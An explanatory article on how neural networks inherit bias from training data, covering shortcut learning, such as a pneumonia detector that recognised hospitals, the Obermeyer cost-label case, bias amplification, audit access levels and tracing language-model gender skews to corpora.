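# Bias that neural networks inherit from training data, and the limits of inspecting them after training

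## What inherited bias is and what an auditor can examine

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such networks interpret X-rays, score loan applications and, as large language models, write text. During training, a network learns whatever patterns in the examples help it give the right answers. Some of these patterns reflect accidents in data collection or the prejudices of the people who produced the data. Inherited bias is the systematic error or unfairness that results. An auditor, who may work for the developer, a regulator, a buyer or a university, tries to establish what a network has learned from its data and how it will behave in use.

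### How a network learns from examples

Developers usually start with pairs of an input, such as a chest X-ray, and a label, which is the answer they want for it ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the network as a function f_θ that turns an input x into an output y, where θ stands for the parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with each X-ray.

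A loss function measures how far the output lies from the label. For yes-or-no questions developers commonly use cross-entropy: if the network assigns probability p to the correct answer, the loss on that example is −ln p. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of about 2.3. Training tries to lower the average loss L(θ) over all the examples. It does so by gradient descent, which works out for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

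θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of those rates of change, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice the program repeats the step many times, each time estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples. Nothing in the formula refers to lungs, so a change that lowers the loss using a mark in the corner of the image counts as much as one that lowers it using signs of disease, and training can produce a network that relies on either.

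Language models learn by the same procedure, except that the labels come from the text itself. The input is a passage, and the label is the next word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples and feedback to prepare it for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training, so an auditor of a language model has at least two sets of data to consider.

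### Training, test and deployment data

A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will perform well on new cases. Developers therefore split their data. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, and a smaller tuning set, often called the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate accuracy on new cases. Deployment data are the cases the system processes in use, and they often lack labels.

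Developers usually split data into training and test sets at random, which ensures that the test set resembles the training set, faults included. Both sets come from the training distribution, the population of cases that supplied the training data. But patients need the model to be accurate on the deployment distribution, the population of cases it is used on. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, and testing on a randomly split test set does not reveal it.

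As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. A test set with the original layout could not have revealed this, since a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers on every picture in it.

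### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has several uses in this field, and a system can be biased in one sense and free of bias in another.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it should represent. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) trace it to unrepresentative sampling and faulty measurement. For example, a bank's records contain repayment outcomes only for the applicants who were granted loans. Dataset bias can also occur without discrimination against people. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because most cows in the training photographs stood on grass.

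Social bias is a model's unjustified difference in its treatment or portrayal of groups of people. It can arise from perfectly accurate data. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a dataset that measures crime without error. It would have no statistical bias, but it would still reflect objectionable features of society, including decisions about which acts count as crimes. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. There is some disagreement about how to respond. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that a predictive model ought to capture existing inequality accurately, for instance in jobseekers' chances of re-employment, so that whoever allocates help can correct for it. That seems right if the decision-maker does make the correction. If an agency instead offers its training places to the highest scorers, an accurate forecast leads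 to unequal treatment.

In statistics, the bias of an estimation procedure is the difference between its average result over many samples and the true value, or E[ĝ] − g for an estimate ĝ of a quantity g. An auditor's estimate of unfairness can be biased in this sense even when the sampling is fair. One common measure of unfairness is the absolute difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves exactly half of each group, the true gap is zero. But an auditor who samples two people at random from each group and reports the absolute difference between the two approval rates will on average report a gap of 37.5 percentage points, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. With fifty people from each group, the average is still about 8 points.

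Engineers also use "bias" for a parameter, the constant that a unit adds to its sum. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025), for instance, gives separate update rules for "weights" and "bias". This usage is unrelated to fairness or faulty data.

### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how dataset bias can go undetected in an ordinary test. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They took a standard image network already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on X-rays. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%),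 tuning (10%) and test (20%) groups, and used all the Indiana images only for testing.

The labels were imperfect because researchers at Mount Sinai used an algorithm to infer them from radiologists' reports. When they checked the algorithm against reports labelled by hand, it identified 34 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018, preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*).

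The study reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
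| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana, so a developer with no outside data would have reported 0.931.

The gap arose because pneumonia was much more common in one collection than in the others. It appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. In the pooled data, more than nine in ten images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five images without it came from NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image reached an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the task.

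Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the image alone. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. But the token was not necessary. In a sample of NIH images, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 image regions, on average. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those of its inpatient wards without error. The emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and its images were archived with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

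These results show that the hospital could be identified from the image, but not that the pneumonia detector used that information. To test this, the researchers retrained the detector on five artificial collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were distributed between the two. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the detector performed on the original systems, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. When 5% of patients at each system had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the original systems and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on the original systems and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683.

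The jointly trained network had learned something about pneumonia, though the pooled test greatly exaggerated how much. Within a single hospital system, where recognizing the system is no help, it still scored 0.733 and 0.805, and its 0.815 in Indiana is no worse. Geirhos and colleagues therefore went too far when they later wrote that the original model had managed its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 is wide, running from 0.745 to 0.885. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so part of the difference between hospitals may come from labelling rather than from the patients.

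### Four kinds of access

What an auditor could have found out about this detector depends on what the hospital or developer agreed to hand over.

| Access | What the auditor holds | Question the auditor can answer | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, labels, records of their origin | Which skews could the network have learned? | Pneumonia in 34.2% of images at one hospital system, 1.2% at another |
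| Training run | Code, settings, saved intermediate versions, the means to retrain | Does a change in the data change the behaviour? | Retraining with equal pneumonia rates |
| Outputs | The network's answers to inputs of the auditor's choice | How does it behave on these cases? | The AUC in Indiana |
| Internals | Parameters and activations | What information does the network compute, and how does it use it? | Whether activations differ more by hospital than by disease |

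Terms for an auditor's level of access are not standardized. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to outputs alone "black-box" and full access to internals "white-box", and put data, code and documentation under "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. Readers of an audit described as white-box should therefore check whether the auditor had access to the training data.

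*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats a system's outputs as the minimum for any audit, because they are concrete, faithful evidence of how the audited system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues consider outputs alone insufficient for a rigorous audit, because an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought of. In the X-ray case, an auditor who thought only of testing more images from the same two hospitals would have found nothing wrong.

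In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what information these networks received about the audited model. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. In another experiment, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network that saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance at detecting the substitution, but it improved with access to the raw score and the hidden layers. Outputs are therefore faithful evidence of a model's behavior only if the developer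 reports them honestly. The audited models in both experiments were tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the numbers should not be applied to a commercial language model.

Most third-party assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also describes external researchers as having less access than the companies' own teams. Training data are especially hard to obtain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose; the average was about 40 out of 100, and training data were among the most opaque topics. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.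 *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early disclosures vague; OpenAI's lists categories such as publicly available internet sources, licensed data and synthetic data, which are too broad to show whom the data leave out.

Anyone can inspect the parameters and activations of a downloadable model, but developers often don't fully disclose the training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some developers do disclose their data. A Swiss public consortium, for example, released its model's weights, data and training code together.

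Most outside auditors therefore have to rely on post-hoc analysis, which means trying to understand a network after training, without changing the training. It includes testing the network's outputs on new cases and studying its internals. Zech and colleagues' test on the Indiana images was post-hoc analysis, but the best evidence that the detector had used the hospital as a cue came from their retraining experiment, which falls outside this category.

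## How training turns a pattern in the data into behaviour

Lowering the average loss can produce a biased model in three main ways. The data may contain a misleading correlation, such as the one between hospital and pneumonia, the data may include too few examples of some group of people, or the labels may measure something other than what the developer wants to know. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a finer classification with nine sources of bias, including the annotators who supply labels and the feedback that occurs when a model's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

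### When a cue outweighs the real signal

Suppose a network has to answer a yes-or-no question from two pieces of evidence, and both answers are equally common. One piece of evidence is a cue, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, which agrees with the label in 95% of training cases. The other is the real signal, such as a shadow on the lung, which agrees with the label in 85%. The two are also independent given the label, so among patients with pneumonia, the marker is wrong equally often whether the shadow is right or wrong.

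Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and Bayes' rule gives those frequencies. Each piece of evidence moves the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no") up or down by a fixed weight:

cue: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

real signal: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

If the cue and the signal both point to "yes", the log-odds are about 4.7, a 99% probability of "yes". When they conflict, the prediction always matches the cue. For example, if the cue points to "yes" and the signal to "no", the log-odds are 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, a 77% probability of "yes".

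| Cue | Real signal | Share of training cases | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.75% | Right, with 99% confidence |
| Right | Wrong | 14.25% | Right, with 77% confidence |
| Wrong | Right | 4.25% | Wrong, with 77% confidence |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.75% | Wrong, with 99% confidence |

The network is right in 95% of training cases, as often as the cue alone. Using the signal as well never changes an answer, but it lowers the average loss from 0.20 to 0.14 because it makes the network's confidence more accurate.

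If the network is moved to a hospital where the cue agrees with the label only half the time, its answers still follow the cue. Its accuracy drops to 50%, but its average confidence stays at about 88%. A network that used only the signal would be right 85% of the time, both at this hospital and on the original test set. Because the first network scored 95% on that test set, a developer choosing by test accuracy would have rejected the one that used only the signal.

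The network is the best possible predictor for the training distribution, so more data of the same kind would only pin down its two weights more precisely. If the cue agreed with the label in fewer than 85% of training cases, the network would follow the signal when the two conflict. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured a similar effect in images. They laid a texture over photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the class. They then trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the activations of six pretrained networks, whose parameters stayed fixed. On test images where texture and object pointed to different classes, average accuracy was 57% if the texture had matched the class at the chance rate of 10% in training, 45% if it had matched in 75% of cases,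 and 11% if it had always matched.

### When a group has too few examples

The average loss counts every example equally, so a group's influence on training depends on its size. If group B supplies 2% of the examples and group A the rest, then

L = 0.98 L_A + 0.02 L_B

Suppose group A makes up 98% of the training data and group B 2%, and a change in the parameters lowers A's average loss by 0.01 but raises B's by 0.40. The average loss over all the data falls by 0.0098 − 0.0080 = 0.0018, so the change counts as an improvement, although B's loss rises forty times as much as A's falls. Even without such a conflict, a few examples give a poor estimate of how the evidence relates to the label in group B. Both problems can arise with correct labels and fair sampling, because a representative sample of a population contains few members of its small minorities.

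*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this reasoning to the automated scoring of students who are still learning English. Standard training gives these students' work little weight, so other students should receive undeserved high scores more often, and the learners should receive undeserved low scores more often. The best-known figures come from face analysis, where Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes the gap to training sets built from the faces that were easiest to find. That is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from outside, so their results do not establish the cause.

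Making a network larger does not reliably fix bias. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives the errors mathematically for a simplified model of a neural network and finds that some differences in test error between groups remain however many parameters the model has.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of a faulty label. It examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs, who could then receive extra help from nurses and more appointments. The developers had no direct record of need, so they trained the system to predict the coming year's medical costs from insurance claims, leaving race out of the inputs. The system was not a deep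 network, but a deep network trained on the same label would have had the same target.

The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

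The score predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to Black patients' experience of the health system. The score therefore predicted cost accurately but underestimated Black patients' need relative to White patients'. A held-out test set could not have revealed this bias, because its label was also cost.

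To isolate the label's effect, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
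| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but their review had reduced the bias much less. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score.

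### Why networks use shortcuts they do not need

In the worked example, the cue predicted the label better than the real signal did, but often the real signal is sufficient by itself. A photograph that shows someone's hair also shows its colour, so the person's gender adds no useful information for classifying hair colour. Yet networks trained in the usual way use gender anyway, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Several rules fit such data equally well, a situation researchers call underspecification, so something in the training process has to favour one of them.

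Simplicity is one possible explanation for which cue a network learns when several predict the label equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues predicted the label perfectly. In one, every image of a given class had the same colour, shape, size and orientation. At test time they mixed these properties in all combinations to see which one each network used. They trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different starting parameters. All three kinds relied mainly on colour, with an accuracy near 100% when the researchers scored the answers by colour. For two of the three, accuracy on every other property was at the chance level of one in three. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no single property fully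 accounted for their answers.

Scimeca and colleagues measured how simple each cue was by looking for the smallest network of one type that could learn to label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Networks adopted the cues in the same order. The proposed reason is that simple rules take up far more of the space of possible parameters. According to earlier theoretical work, the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, a is a positive constant and b is a constant.

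The researchers also took networks that already relied on one cue, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation shifted towards colour as the disturbance grew, while those that had used colour kept using it. This supports the explanation, although shape was more stable than size in this test, the reverse of their order in the first experiment. The complexity estimates cover only the four properties of drawn shapes, so applying the explanation to ethnicity in photographs is an extrapolation.

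*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks rely on a few simple, coarse patterns in images even though a larger number of fine ones predict the label better. In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, the simpler of the two, and did not change when the photograph was replaced. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this task, isolated the top-ranked components of what the networks had learned, and found that networks do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore contain a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

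Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea into a prediction about the amount of data. They treat training as a search for the rule p with the lowest total cost in bits:

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to record the labels because the rule is imperfect. If the real rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 10,000 examples. More data can also do harm, because with enough examples the rule that needs the fewest bits in total may be a still more complicated one that works out where each example came from and uses cues peculiar to that source. The researchers tested the theory on images of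 digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched features in the predicted order. The harmful case resembles the pneumonia detector, which could use the difference between hospitals only because its images revealed where they came from.

### The pull towards large margins

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to switch to a better feature later. Their explanation starts from the loss. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the model's output is f(x), the margin, y·f(x), is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. Cross-entropy then equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. It never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins even after every answer is right. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and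 adds up the results, this leads towards the max-margin solution, the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

Puli and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself, a perfect signal. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of cases, multiplied by 10. The other 298 were random noise. A weight of 1 on the signal gives a margin of 1, but a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin wherever the shortcut is right. The shortcut is wrong in about 100 examples, and the model can fit those using chance patterns in the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect signal if the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut's scale and the number of noise inputs are large enough.

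The trained model behaved as the proof predicts. It classified all the training examples correctly, with a loss of around one billionth, but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. This result depends heavily on the factor of 10, so it matters most for shortcuts that are also prominent. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found an example in a standard set of coloured digits, where the two directions of greatest variation between images mostly captured colour.

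If large margins cause the problem, a different loss should reduce it without any change to the data. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that penalise overly large margins, which pushes all examples towards similar margins. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the model handles worst.

| Task | Possible shortcut | Ordinary cross-entropy | Four alternative losses |
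|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Every alternative loss did better on every task. But each figure averages only two runs, and the hair colour result with the ordinary loss varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 9.4 points). Networks trained with the new losses still got 17% to 32% of the worst group wrong, so margins are probably not the whole cause. The two explanations are compatible, because simplicity can explain which cue a network picks up first, and the pull towards large margins can explain why that cue keeps its influence.

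### Whether the type of network matters

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, or vision transformers, which divide it into patches and learn which patches to combine. Both types use shortcuts. Park and colleagues trained a small network of each type to recognise shapes in images where the texture nearly always indicated the correct shape. When texture and shape conflicted, the convolutional network identified the shape correctly in 5.6% of cases and the transformer in 3.8%.

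Comparisons that do find a difference disagree about which architecture is more susceptible. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a small white square in a different place for each class, then tested networks on images with and without it. When the square was missing, convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, and transformers with position encodings, which mark where each patch lies, lost the most. According to the abstract, transformers without these encodings are especially dependent on the shortcut, but in the results section they are close to convolutional networks, so that part of the comparison is unusable. By contrast, in Park and colleagues' experiment with textured digits, after training with a perfectly reliable texture, a small transformer-like network was right on 48% of conflicting images and a small convolutional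 network on 3%. Each design is plausibly more open to some kinds of cue than to others, and an auditor cannot use the architecture to rule out a shortcut.

Training history also affects shortcut learning. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found more of it in networks trained from scratch than in fine-tuned pretrained networks. But fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut. Park and colleagues first trained networks on photographs whose added texture matched the class only at the chance rate. These networks had 31% accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with their class. After one pass through data in which the texture predicted the class, accuracy fell to 5%, and after 48 passes it fell to zero.

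### How a model amplifies a skew

A model's outputs can be more skewed than its training data. Suppose 67% of the training pictures of people cooking show women, and a network must name the cook's gender in a picture that gives no other clue. The best estimate is a 67% probability that the cook is a woman. If the network always outputs the most likely answer, it will output "woman" every time, turning a 67/33 split into 100/0. Drawing answers at random in the proportion 67 to 33 would preserve the split, but would be right only 56% of the time instead of 67%. Maximising accuracy under uncertainty therefore amplifies the skew. A language model that always outputs the most likely next word amplifies skews in the same way.

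Zhao, Wang and colleagues were the first to measure this effect, in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). Their system named the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. For each activity, they compared the proportion of women among the people doing it in the training labels with the proportion in the system's output on new images. For cooking, the proportion rose from 66% to 84%, less than the 100% in the example because most pictures contain evidence of gender. Across 212 activities, the average skew grew by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had made up more than 70% of the training examples. Amplification appeared in only about 46% of activities.

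*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure mixes different effects and ignores how common each group is overall. It proposed measuring each direction separately, for example how much a person's group changes the predicted activity. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used the new measure to test when amplification occurs. The study labelled image classes "positive" or "negative" and created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, more often for one label than for the other. Amplification was absent when group and label were unrelated, generally grew with the skew in the data, and disappeared when the skew was total and could not increase further.

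Whether training amplified or reduced the skew depended on which was easier to recognise, the group or the class. When inverted colours defined the group, they were easy to detect, and amplification was strongest early in training, before the networks had learned much about the objects. When the networks instead had to detect inversion and the object defined the group, early training reduced the skew. The worked example behaves in the same way. With a cue that is right 95% of the time and a signal that is right 85%, every answer follows the cue, so a 95/5 association becomes 100/0. If the two figures are exchanged, every answer follows the signal. The cue then agrees with the label in 85% of the training cases but with the network's answer in only 81.5%, so the skew shrinks.

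Model size had a less regular effect. Hall and colleagues found that medium-sized networks amplified bias least. They suggest that small networks can learn only the easy feature, group membership, while large ones can use it to become more confident. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, gave the best accuracy at 0.00019 but the least amplification at 0.00052, so tuning for accuracy did not minimise amplification. Subramonian and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical result, that a particular penalty or training time may avoid amplification.

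In image generators, the skew also depends on settings that users can change after training. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studied diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. On coloured digits, the same trained model reduced the skew of its training data when it used few steps and amplified it when it used many. Generated faces showed the same trend.

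## Tracing a language model's bias back to its training text

If a language model usually writes about engineers as men, the habit could come from the web pages in its training data, from the examples its developer fine-tuned it on, or from the way it picks each next word. To investigate the role of the data, researchers count how often the pattern occurs in the training text, compare models whose data they know, or estimate how the model would change without certain texts. Counting gives the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the model resembles its data. Estimating the effect of removing texts comes closest to testing whether they caused the habit.

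### Counting words in the corpus

Counting requires access to the training text, which few developers provide. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and Dolma, the public corpus it was trained on. Dolma contains about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly in English.

For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents that mentioned it. They split these into sentences and counted the gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in sentences that named the occupation. The association of occupation o with gender g is

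C_o(g) = Σ_y 1[o appears in y] × (number of words for gender g in y)

Here y runs over the sentences, and the bracket equals 1 if the sentence names the occupation and 0 otherwise. The women's share is C_o(female) divided by the total for both genders. If sentences about plumbers contained 80 male words and 20 female ones, the women's share would be 20%. In Dolma, the women's share exceeded 50% for only 28 of the 220 occupations and was highest for homemakers, at 84.8%.

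The researchers then had the model continue 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", 50 times each under four settings for choosing the next word. They did the same, with reworded prompts, for two fine-tuned versions of the model, which brought the total to more than three million texts. They kept the texts whose gendered words were all male or all female, and computed the average change from corpus to output:

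average change = (1/220) Σ_o (G_o − T_o)

G_o is women's share of the generated texts about occupation o, and T_o is women's share in the corpus. The table gives the change in percentage points, with two groups of occupations for comparison.

| Model | Further training | All occupations | Installation and repair | Life and social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | None | −8.52 | −14.10 | −5.38 |
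| OLMo 7B SFT | Example instructions with answers | +10.53 | −3.35 | +31.62 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | The same, plus pairs of preferred and rejected answers | +27.12 | +7.13 | +51.78 |

A negative number means that women appear less often in the output than in the corpus. Since most occupations in the corpus already skew male, the base model amplified the skew. But part of the −8.52 may come from the method, because the corpus figure counts words and the output figure counts whole texts. If every text contained two gendered words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female, 9% of texts would be all female and 49% all male. All-female texts would then make up under 16% of the texts kept, not 30%. The distortion is smaller in real texts, which tend to stay with one person and one pronoun.

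Fine-tuning reversed the overall direction of the bias. In the data for the SFT version, 61% of associations were male and 39% female, which was more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, the rejected answers were more skewed than the preferred ones, which may have taught the Instruct version to mention women more. But the increase was smallest in occupations that men traditionally dominate, so part of the stereotype remained. The comparison with the base model is imperfect because the base model completed unfinished sentences, while the fine-tuned versions responded to requests, such as to describe a suitable candidate.

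Thaler and colleagues also calculated the correlation between women's share in the corpus and their share in the output. A correlation of 1 means the two shares rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. They report a strong correlation for the base model across all prompt types and settings, and a moderate to low one for the fine-tuned versions.

Even a strong correlation does not prove that the counted sentences caused the model's behaviour. Other English text reflects the same division of labour, so the base model's output would probably also correlate with a corpus it never saw. The model may also have learned its associations from text the researchers did not count, such as descriptions of nursing that never use the word "nurse". In that case, balancing the pronouns in the counted sentences would change the output less than the correlation suggests.

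Developers run into this problem when they try to use such counts to design a dataset. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in employment statistics. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, matching that rate in the training data is not enough, and no known training method achieves the goal. They add that the field lacks studies that quantitatively connect imbalances in data to bias in models across every stage of training.

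### Comparing models trained on known data

A stronger test is to check whether differences between corpora reappear in the writing of models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, first checked whether similar corpora differ at all. They chose C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which all come from the same public archive of web pages and were filtered in similar ways. A small language model, trained on 160 million tokens from each, identified the source of new passages correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two machine learning researchers told C4 from FineWeb correctly 63% of the time, compared with about 88% for the classifier and 50% for guessing. Computer vision researchers had been running similar source-identification tests on image collections since 2011.

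No single property explained the result. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the accuracy for C4 and FineWeb from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier given only word frequencies still reached 63.5%. When another language model rewrote the passages with as little formatting as possible, accuracy fell to 66.0%. The corpora therefore differ in format and vocabulary. They also differ in subject matter, because some filters remove more advertising or keep more educational pages.

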